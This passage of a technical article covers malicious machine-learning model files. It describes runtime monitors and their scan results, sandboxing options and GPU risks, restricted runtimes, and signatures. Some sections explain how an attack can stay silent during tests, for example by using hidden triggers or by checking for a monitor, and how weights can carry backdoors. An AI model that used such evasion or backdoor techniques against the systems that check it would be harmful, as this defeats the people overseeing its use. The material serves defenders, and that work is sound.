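Both monitors are slower than static scanners. ModelShield takes a median of 12.3 seconds per model, not counting the download, and finishes 90% of models within 35.5 seconds. ModelScan's median is 2.3 seconds. RE-MOAT's developers measured its average overhead on a laptop at up to about 2.3 seconds for preparation and 3.2 seconds for recording, on top of the model's normal running time.

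### Malicious models in circulation

Ali and Case also used ModelShield to look for real attacks. They scanned 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026, of which 105,000 were on Hugging Face, 30,000 on the Chinese site ModelScope and 10,000 on Kaggle. They confirmed 41 malicious models, or about one in 3,500, all of them on Hugging Face. None of the 41 was in a TensorFlow format. Nineteen were pickle files, nine were PyTorch models and the rest used other Python-based formats.

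This doesn't show that TensorFlow models are safer. TensorFlow and Keras models together made up only 0.8% of those scanned, or about 1,160. If they were malicious as often as the other models, the expected number of finds would be:

1,160 × 41 / 145,000 ≈ 0.33

The most likely number of malicious models in the sample would then be zero. Even if one in 1,000 TensorFlow models were malicious, a sample of this size would contain none about 31% of the time.

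Most of the 41 models look like experiments by security researchers. The names of 31 contain "bypass" or "poc" (proof of concept), and three accounts uploaded 19 of them. When ModelShield detected them, 35 had no recorded downloads. Ali and Case describe two as real malware. One gave an attacker remote control of the machine and had 108 downloads in the three days before they found it. The other collected information about the machine and sent it to outside servers.

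Two static scanners together flagged all 41 models that ModelShield detected. Fickling, which scans pickle files, flagged all 19 pickle models, and ModelAudit flagged the other 22. Ali and Case's own results therefore contradict their claim that the 41 include models no other scanner in the comparison detected.

ModelShield's warnings are correct much more often than those of static scanners. On a subset of 10,000 models, the static scanners together flagged 565, but a manual check confirmed only eight (1.4%) as malicious. Checking all 565 at ten minutes each would take about 94 hours.

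ModelShield found five of the eight. Two others crashed the loading software before the attack could run. The third read a sensitive file but did nothing else that ModelShield flags as harmful. So the 41 models from the full scan are probably an undercount, and an attack that every tool missed wouldn't appear in either number. Ali and Case kept scanning Hugging Face until 19 August 2026. They report scanning 224,164 models and finding another 105 malicious ones, including two that they describe as real malware.

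Larger counts call for caution because only a small share of flags were confirmed. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) studied 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's database had flagged by January 2026. The study relied on the database's verdicts, and a flag doesn't prove that a model is malicious. The flagged model that appears most often in public code is one that Hugging Face made for testing software.

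Nguyen and colleagues found 3,757 flagged models in public code on GitHub, across 5,040 projects. They analysed code from 817 of these projects in detail and found no recurring pattern of developers checking where a model came from or whether it was safe. Only 20 of the 817 projects used TensorFlow, but if developers treat SavedModels the same way, a malicious one could also reach many projects before anyone examined it.

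### Attacks that stay silent during the test

A monitor can record an attack only if the attack runs during monitoring. An attack may run only when the model receives a particular picture, on a certain date or on a machine with a certain name, and Ali and Case acknowledge that ModelShield can miss such attacks. A picture of random pixels is very unlikely to contain a specific trigger. If an attack runs on only one day of the year, a test on any other day will miss it.

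If the attacker uses the gating formula, a file operator that supplies one of the two answers runs even without the trigger. If the attacker uses a real branch, TensorFlow runs the file operator only when the condition is true, so a test without the trigger produces the same kind of record as a harmless model.

The tester should call every signature, not just `serving_default`, ideally several times and with real inputs like those the model will receive in use. Decoy files, such as a fake login key, give an attack something to find. These measures make the test more likely to expose a backdoor, but a clean result still applies only to the inputs and conditions tested.

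Missing software, such as a custom operator's library, can also keep an attack from running, as can a malformed node that crashes the process first. In either case, the tester should record the model as unexamined. Digregorio and colleagues did this by leaving out files with missing dependencies, but an automated system might treat a run without warnings as a pass.

An attacker may also write code that checks for the monitor and does nothing harmful while it is running. RE-MOAT has no protection against this. Its developers know of no malicious model that does this, but attackers have had little reason to try it while few sites monitor running models. Ali and Case say the monitored process can't detect ModelShield's recording program, because that program runs in the kernel. Malicious code could still check for other signs of a test, such as a machine with no personal files.

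### Attacks on the output

Neither monitor can detect an attack that only makes the model return wrong answers. Even if the tester enters the one number for which the altered 5x graph returns 4x, the process makes no unusual system calls.

Digregorio and colleagues found that the overhead of monitoring predictions hardly depends on the size of the model, because matrix multiplication makes no system calls. For the same reason, an attacker could add a large neural network as a trigger detector without adding anything suspicious to the record. The researchers exclude attacks on predictions from their threat model, so RE-MOAT's perfect score doesn't measure its ability to detect them.

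## Sandboxes and restricted runtimes

Unlike a scanner or a monitor, a sandbox can stop an attack without recognising it. For example, the extra `SaveV2` node in the copy of MobileNet overwrites another model's values at every prediction. If the sandbox blocks writes to that model's folder, the node fails even if nobody has noticed it. It would also fail if it were set to trigger only after a year, because the sandbox applies to every prediction, not just a test run.

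A sandbox also restricts harmless models. A photo classifier that opens pictures by their path stops working until someone gives it access to the picture folder. Attacks that only change the model's output need no forbidden access, so a sandbox doesn't prevent them.

### What separates the model from the host

Every program on a Linux machine depends on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls files, memory and network connections. (It is unrelated to the kernels of TensorFlow's operators.) A malicious model can misuse access that the sandbox permits or exploit a bug to break out. The common types of sandbox differ mainly in how hard they are to break out of.

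A container gives a program its own view of the machine's folders, processes and network, but all containers on a machine share one Linux kernel. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox*, a guide to isolating containers on Google's servers, warns that the software that starts containers often runs as a privileged user and can make most system calls. A flaw in this software or in the Linux kernel could let a process escape its container and read another customer's data.

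TensorFlow's older security policy recommends a sandbox such as nsjail. According to its manual page, NsJail (2017), the tool gives a program its own view of the machine, limits its resources and filters its system calls. The administrator lists the permitted calls, and Linux refuses the rest. This keeps the program from reaching many Linux bugs, but each permitted call still goes directly to the host's kernel. The main drawback is the work of writing the list. If it leaves out a call that TensorFlow needs, the model fails, and a TensorFlow update may need a call that isn't on the list.

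gVisor, an open-source project, puts a program called the Sentry between the application and the Linux kernel. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, the Sentry has its own version of every system call it supports and never passes one directly to the host. A filter also restricts the Sentry itself, which normally can't open new files or create network sockets on the host. An attacker who takes over the Sentry therefore needs another bug in the few calls that remain.

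gVisor makes system calls slower, which matters most for programs that do many small reads and writes. Since matrix multiplication makes no system calls, the delay should affect loading more than predictions. Google Cloud lists machine-learning programs that run on ordinary processors among those that suit gVisor well.

A virtual machine runs the model under a second operating system on simulated hardware. The second system takes time to start and needs its own memory. gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* claims that gVisor avoids both the delay and the extra memory use, starting about as fast as an ordinary process, though this is the project's own advertising. gVisor's developers are more cautious about security, pointing out that code for simulating hardware can be more complex than a system call, so a virtual machine isn't automatically safer.

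| Type | Barrier | Main cost | Effect of using a graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | separate view of files, processes and network | very small | the model can reach the host's graphics driver |
| NsJail | separate view and a system-call filter | writing and maintaining the filter | the filter has to permit calls to the driver |
| gVisor | the Sentry and a filter around it | slower system calls | permitted calls pass through to the driver |
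| Virtual machine | second operating system and simulated hardware | memory and starting time | the model may control the graphics card directly |

### What access to a graphics processor weakens

TensorFlow uses an NVIDIA graphics processor (GPU) through a driver, part of which runs inside the host's Linux kernel. A bug in the driver can therefore let an attacker bypass the sandbox.

gVisor's *GPU Support* explains that the Sentry forwards GPU calls to the driver almost unchanged. It forwards only the calls on a fixed list, so bugs in unsupported features stay out of reach, but a bug in a permitted call remains exploitable. gVisor also adds no isolation inside the hardware and doesn't check the memory areas that the GPU reads and writes directly. Its developers advise users to install driver updates promptly even if they use gVisor. Each release supports only certain driver versions, so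 administrators may have to update both together.

The software that sets up the GPU for containers adds another risk. Wiz found a container escape through NVIDIA's Container Toolkit (CVE-2024-0132). The toolkit places devices, libraries and programs in the container before the container software has set its security boundaries, so a bug at that point can affect the host before the model starts.

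A virtual machine can avoid the host's driver by controlling the graphics card directly. Docker's *Enable NVIDIA GPU passthrough* describes how Linux assigns the whole card to one virtual machine. This requires a card that nothing else is using, and Docker still calls the feature experimental. Passthrough also makes the card easier to attack. TensorFlow's developers warn that GPU bugs might let attackers leave malicious code running on a card, which could affect the next customer who uses it.

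For a small image classifier, it may be simplest to run the untrusted model without a GPU and accept slower predictions.

### A policy for one inference process

Suppose a company wants to offer a downloaded image classifier as a service. A small program outside the sandbox receives customers' pictures and passes them to TensorFlow through a local channel, so TensorFlow doesn't need a network connection. The company applies these rules before TensorFlow loads the model, because initialisation functions run during loading:

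| Rule | What it means here |
|---|---|
| No outbound network | TensorFlow can't contact other computers or look up their names |
| Read-only model folder | TensorFlow can read the model and its own installation but can't change either |
| No credentials | the sandbox contains no login keys, cloud passwords or access tokens |
| Unprivileged user | TensorFlow runs under an account that has no rights to the company's other files |
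| Limits on time and memory | for example, two seconds per picture and 4 GB of memory |

NsJail has settings for read-only folders, separate networks and limits on processor time, memory and the number of processes. With gVisor alone, a program can still read and write the files in its container and make network connections, as in an ordinary container. If the container includes a login key and has network access, a malicious model can steal the key without breaking out of gVisor.

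The policy should suit most image classifiers, since it doesn't block any action that RE-MOAT lists as expected for TensorFlow predictions. A ban on starting programs may need an exception for `uname`. The company can choose the time and memory limits by measuring a harmless model of similar size. Loading needs its own time limit, because it can take much longer than a prediction.

Credentials can also come from outside the files. Cloud servers often have a metadata service, an internal address where programs can look up information about the machine they run on. Google Cloud recommends blocking sandboxed programs from it because the responses can include the project's ID and the server's name. Google Cloud also warns that databases, storage drivers and other services outside the sandbox need their own protection if the sandboxed program can reach them.

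The company can test the policy by running an ordinary program in the same sandbox. The program should try to read a decoy key, change a file in the model's folder and connect to one of the company's other servers, and each attempt should fail.

### How the policy affects the four TensorAbuse attacks

The four attacks by Zhu and colleagues all depend on access that this policy removes:

| Attack | What stops it | What remains |
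|---|---|---|
| File leak | the login key isn't in the sandbox, and the model can't connect to the attacker | other readable data can leave through predictions |
| IP exposure | the model can't connect to the attacker | predictions can still reveal details that the model can read |
| Code execution | the model can't write to a folder from which other programs load code | a memory error could still run code inside the sandbox |
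| Shell access | the host's login-key folder isn't in the sandbox, and the model can't send the username | a bug in the sandbox could still give access to the host |

The file leak and shell access are each blocked by two rules, so one mistake in the policy doesn't immediately let them succeed. Only the network rule prevents IP exposure. It has to cover DNS lookups as well as ordinary connections, because an attacker can hide data in the name being looked up.

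The code execution attack needs a writable folder. If TensorFlow requires one for temporary files, the company should give it an empty folder that no other program uses, prevent Python from loading code from there, and delete the folder afterwards. Code that runs despite these measures is still inside the sandbox, with no credentials and no network.

The limits on time and memory prevent a model from disrupting other programs with an endless loop or an enormous array, but they don't stop any of the four attacks. gVisor relies on Linux's own resource limits, so administrators have to set them separately.

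Predictions are the hardest channel to close, because the service exists to send them out. Suppose someone leaves a 400-byte login key in the model's folder by mistake. If the service returns only one of 1,000 labels per picture, each answer carries at most:

log₂(1,000) ≈ 10 bits

The key has 3,200 bits. If the service returns all 1,000 scores as 32-bit numbers, one answer has room for 32,000 bits, more than enough for the whole key. Returning only the label slows the theft but doesn't prevent it, because each answer can still carry about 10 bits and the attacker needs only about 320 answers.

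Customers' pictures are also at risk, because the model has to receive them. A model that keeps state between calls could store one customer's picture and later reveal it to someone who sends the trigger. The company can reduce this risk by running a separate process for each customer and not batching different customers' pictures together.

### Several customers on one server

TensorFlow Serving can load SavedModels from many customers into one process and run them in parallel. A sandbox around that process protects the host but not the customers from one another. All the models have the same permissions, so one customer's graph could use ReadFile to open another customer's model.

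TensorFlow's developers leave it to users to isolate their customers from one another. They also recommend separating the customers' networks, partly so that no customer can send a graph that runs under another's identity. This is reasonable, since TensorFlow can't determine which models belong to the same customer, but a company that only starts the standard server gets none of this protection.

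The safest arrangement is one sandboxed process per customer, but this uses more memory. If TensorFlow needs 500 MB before it loads a model, 100 processes need 50 GB before they load any. The company could start a customer's process only when a request arrives, but that customer would wait longer for the first answer. On Google's servers, each gVisor sandbox surrounds a Pod (a group of containers), so different customers' models should be in different Pods.

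Sandboxes can still share hardware, so an attacker may be able to learn about another customer's data from side effects such as how long a shared processor takes to respond. These side channels can work without any forbidden system call, and gVisor generally doesn't protect against them. Google Cloud advises against sharing a GPU between sandboxed Pods because the GPU doesn't fully isolate them. Customers with very sensitive data may therefore need their own machine.

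A shared process is easier to justify when the company made all the models itself. Under TensorFlow's older policy, it is possible to expose the standard server to an untrusted network if someone has carefully audited its graphs, because a prediction request can't add a new graph. Even then, the policy recommends running the server in a sandbox and under a separate user account with reduced permissions.

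### Runtimes that lack the dangerous operators

A restricted runtime includes only the operators that the permitted models need. If it leaves out the kernel for WriteFile, a model running in it can't use WriteFile. An attacker can get past a scanner's allowlist by hiding a node in a part of the model that the scanner doesn't check, but the hidden node still can't run without its kernel.

LiteRT finds its kernels through an operator resolver, a table that links each operator's name to its code. Mangum explains in an article on microcontrollers that a developer can register all the built-in operators or add them one at a time. LiteRT can't run a node whose operator isn't in the table.

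Google's *Reduce LiteRT binary size* describes a tool that automates the choice. The developer supplies one or more models, and the tool builds a library with the kernels those models use. For one version of MobileNet on a 64-bit Android phone, the library is 382,892 bytes. Google designed the tool to save space, so it includes every supported operator it finds in the models. If a malicious model contains a file operator, the library may include that operator's kernel. The developer should therefore review the operators first or build the library from trusted models.

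TensorFlow has a similar feature, selective registration, for compiling the framework with a chosen set of operators. An English passage in the Japanese article *TFLiteランタイムのカスタムOP実装試行錯誤* calls a LiteRT resolver for chosen operators the equivalent of selective registration. A server that only calculates y = 5x would need little more than `Placeholder`, `Const` and `Mul`. But the company has to compile TensorFlow itself and may have to recompile it for each new type of model.

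### What LiteRT's optional TensorFlow operators bring back

Google's *Select TensorFlow operators* describes an optional LiteRT feature of the same name that adds TensorFlow's core runtime to an app. The C++ program grows from 796 KB to 23.0 MB. A build for one video classifier, with eight LiteRT operators and three from TensorFlow, is only 4.1 MB. The classifier never uses most of the extra code in the full build, but a malicious model could call it.

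File access is one of the abilities that a restricted runtime can regain. flutter_litert, a package for using LiteRT in mobile apps, supports retraining a model on the phone and offers two ways to save the new weights. In the first, the model returns its weights to the app using only built-in operators, and the app writes the file. In the second, the model writes a checkpoint file itself, which requires the TensorFlow operators. The first method is safer for an untrusted model because the app chooses the file.

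Google lists the TensorFlow operators that LiteRT permits, but the list is for compatibility, not security. TensorFlow's copy of the list includes `Abort`, which ends the process. Palo Alto Networks warns that a LiteRT model can use `WriteFile` to overwrite files. That works only if the app's runtime includes a kernel for `WriteFile`, so a developer should check the operators in the finished app and not just those in the model.

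This check is easy to get wrong because the optional operators can be included without anyone explicitly choosing them. In a C++ program, LiteRT turns them on automatically once the developer links the library. In Python, the ordinary TensorFlow package includes them, while a smaller package contains only the LiteRT interpreter. A model may therefore run on a developer's laptop and fail in the phone app. Adding the full set of operators fixes that error but also gives later models more access. A selective build can fix it while adding much less code.

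Apps that use custom or optional TensorFlow operators can't use the standard LiteRT runtime from Google Play services, according to TensorFlow's compatibility guide. They have to supply a modified runtime.

A restricted runtime still needs a sandbox. TensorFlow's older policy describes allowing only a few safe operators as possible "in theory", but recommends a sandbox. Arithmetic operators have had memory errors, and the safety of an allowed custom library depends on how well its code was reviewed. A hidden trigger can also be built entirely from safe arithmetic operators.

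### Rebuilding the graph and loading only the weights

A defender can avoid the downloaded graph altogether. For a well-known architecture such as MobileNet, this takes five steps:

1. Get the architecture's source code from its original developers, not from the person who published the model.
2. Build the model from this code, which creates a new graph and empty variables.
3. Read the downloaded checkpoint as data and compare the names, shapes and types of its values with what the new model expects.
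4. Copy the matching values into the new model.
5. Run both models on the same ordinary inputs, with the downloaded one in a sandbox, and compare their answers.

For the MobileNet described earlier, the third step should find 137 variables, not counting TensorFlow's own bookkeeping entries, and any extra variable needs an explanation. If the answers differ in the last step, the defender may have chosen the wrong settings, or someone may have altered the graph. If the answers agree, the downloaded graph may still contain a trigger, but the defender no longer uses that graph.

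The new model has none of the downloaded file's added operators, malformed nodes or embedded programs, but it still needs code from somewhere. Digregorio and colleagues point out that sharing only weights shifts trust to the architecture, custom layers, input preprocessing and other software, which publishers then have to distribute separately. Using the attacker's Python code for the architecture is worse than loading the SavedModel, because Python code can do more than a graph.

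Publishers can make this easier by sharing weights in a format that has no graph. In Google's *The New Frontier of Security* (2025), Gutierrez and Nacht recommend Safetensors, which stores only weights, and describe it as safe from remote code execution. The format has no features for running code, but a program that reads it can still have a memory error.

### When stored values control a trusted graph

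TensorFlow's developers warn that a trusted graph can still do harm if it takes a file path or network address from an untrusted checkpoint. For example, a company's graph might save unusual pictures for later review and keep the destination folder in a text variable. A malicious checkpoint can change the destination to a public folder, even though every node in the graph is the company's own.

Accepting only numbers, not text, doesn't completely solve this. The older policy describes a graph that uses a variable to choose between a harmless branch and an unsafe one. If the company's graph saves every customer's picture when a variable called `debug` is 1, an attacker can turn this on with a checkpoint that changes one number from 0 to 1.

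The defender should trace what each variable affects in the trusted graph. Variables that affect only the arithmetic can come from the downloaded checkpoint. Paths, addresses and switches for file or network operations should be constants in trusted code or settings the company supplies. TensorFlow's older policy recommends both a careful audit of the graph and a sandbox for services that let users upload checkpoints.

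Even values that affect only the arithmetic can contain a backdoor, which the defender copies along with the rest of the weights. The attacker may not need to change many values. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes proof-of-concept malware that made a network misbehave by applying small patches to its weights in memory while TensorFlow was running. The malware needed access to the running process, but someone who publishes a checkpoint can change the values before anyone downloads it.

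Retraining the rebuilt model from random weights on trusted data removes such a backdoor, but then downloading the model saves the defender little work. Fine-tuning takes less compute but may not remove the backdoor completely.

### What a model signature proves

To sign a model, the publisher calculates a hash of its files and signs the hash with a private key. Users check the signature with the matching public key. Someone who changes the model on a download site can replace `fingerprint.pb`, but can't produce a new signature without the publisher's private key.

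A valid signature proves that the holder of the key signed these exact files. An attacker can create a key and sign a malicious model, so checking that a signature is valid is almost useless unless users know in advance whose signature to expect.

Gutierrez and Nacht also recommend a provenance attestation, a signed record of how the publisher made the model. It can show that the model came from an approved system and was trained with a particular script. They suggest automating the training in an isolated environment, because a signature made on a developer's own computer shows only who signed the result.

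Neither a signature nor a provenance record shows that the model is harmless. Google's recommendations state that they "do not guarantee the absence of malicious intent from the developer". An honest developer can also unknowingly sign a bad model. If a compromised converter adds a branch before the signing step, the signature protects the altered graph from further changes. Provenance can help investigators find the converter afterwards if the record includes it.

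By January 2025, publishers could use Sigstore, SLSA or GitHub's attestation service to sign their models and record how they made them. The study by Nguyen and colleagues a year later suggests that few developers check where a model comes from. A signature protects users only if their software checks it and refuses to load the model when the check fails.
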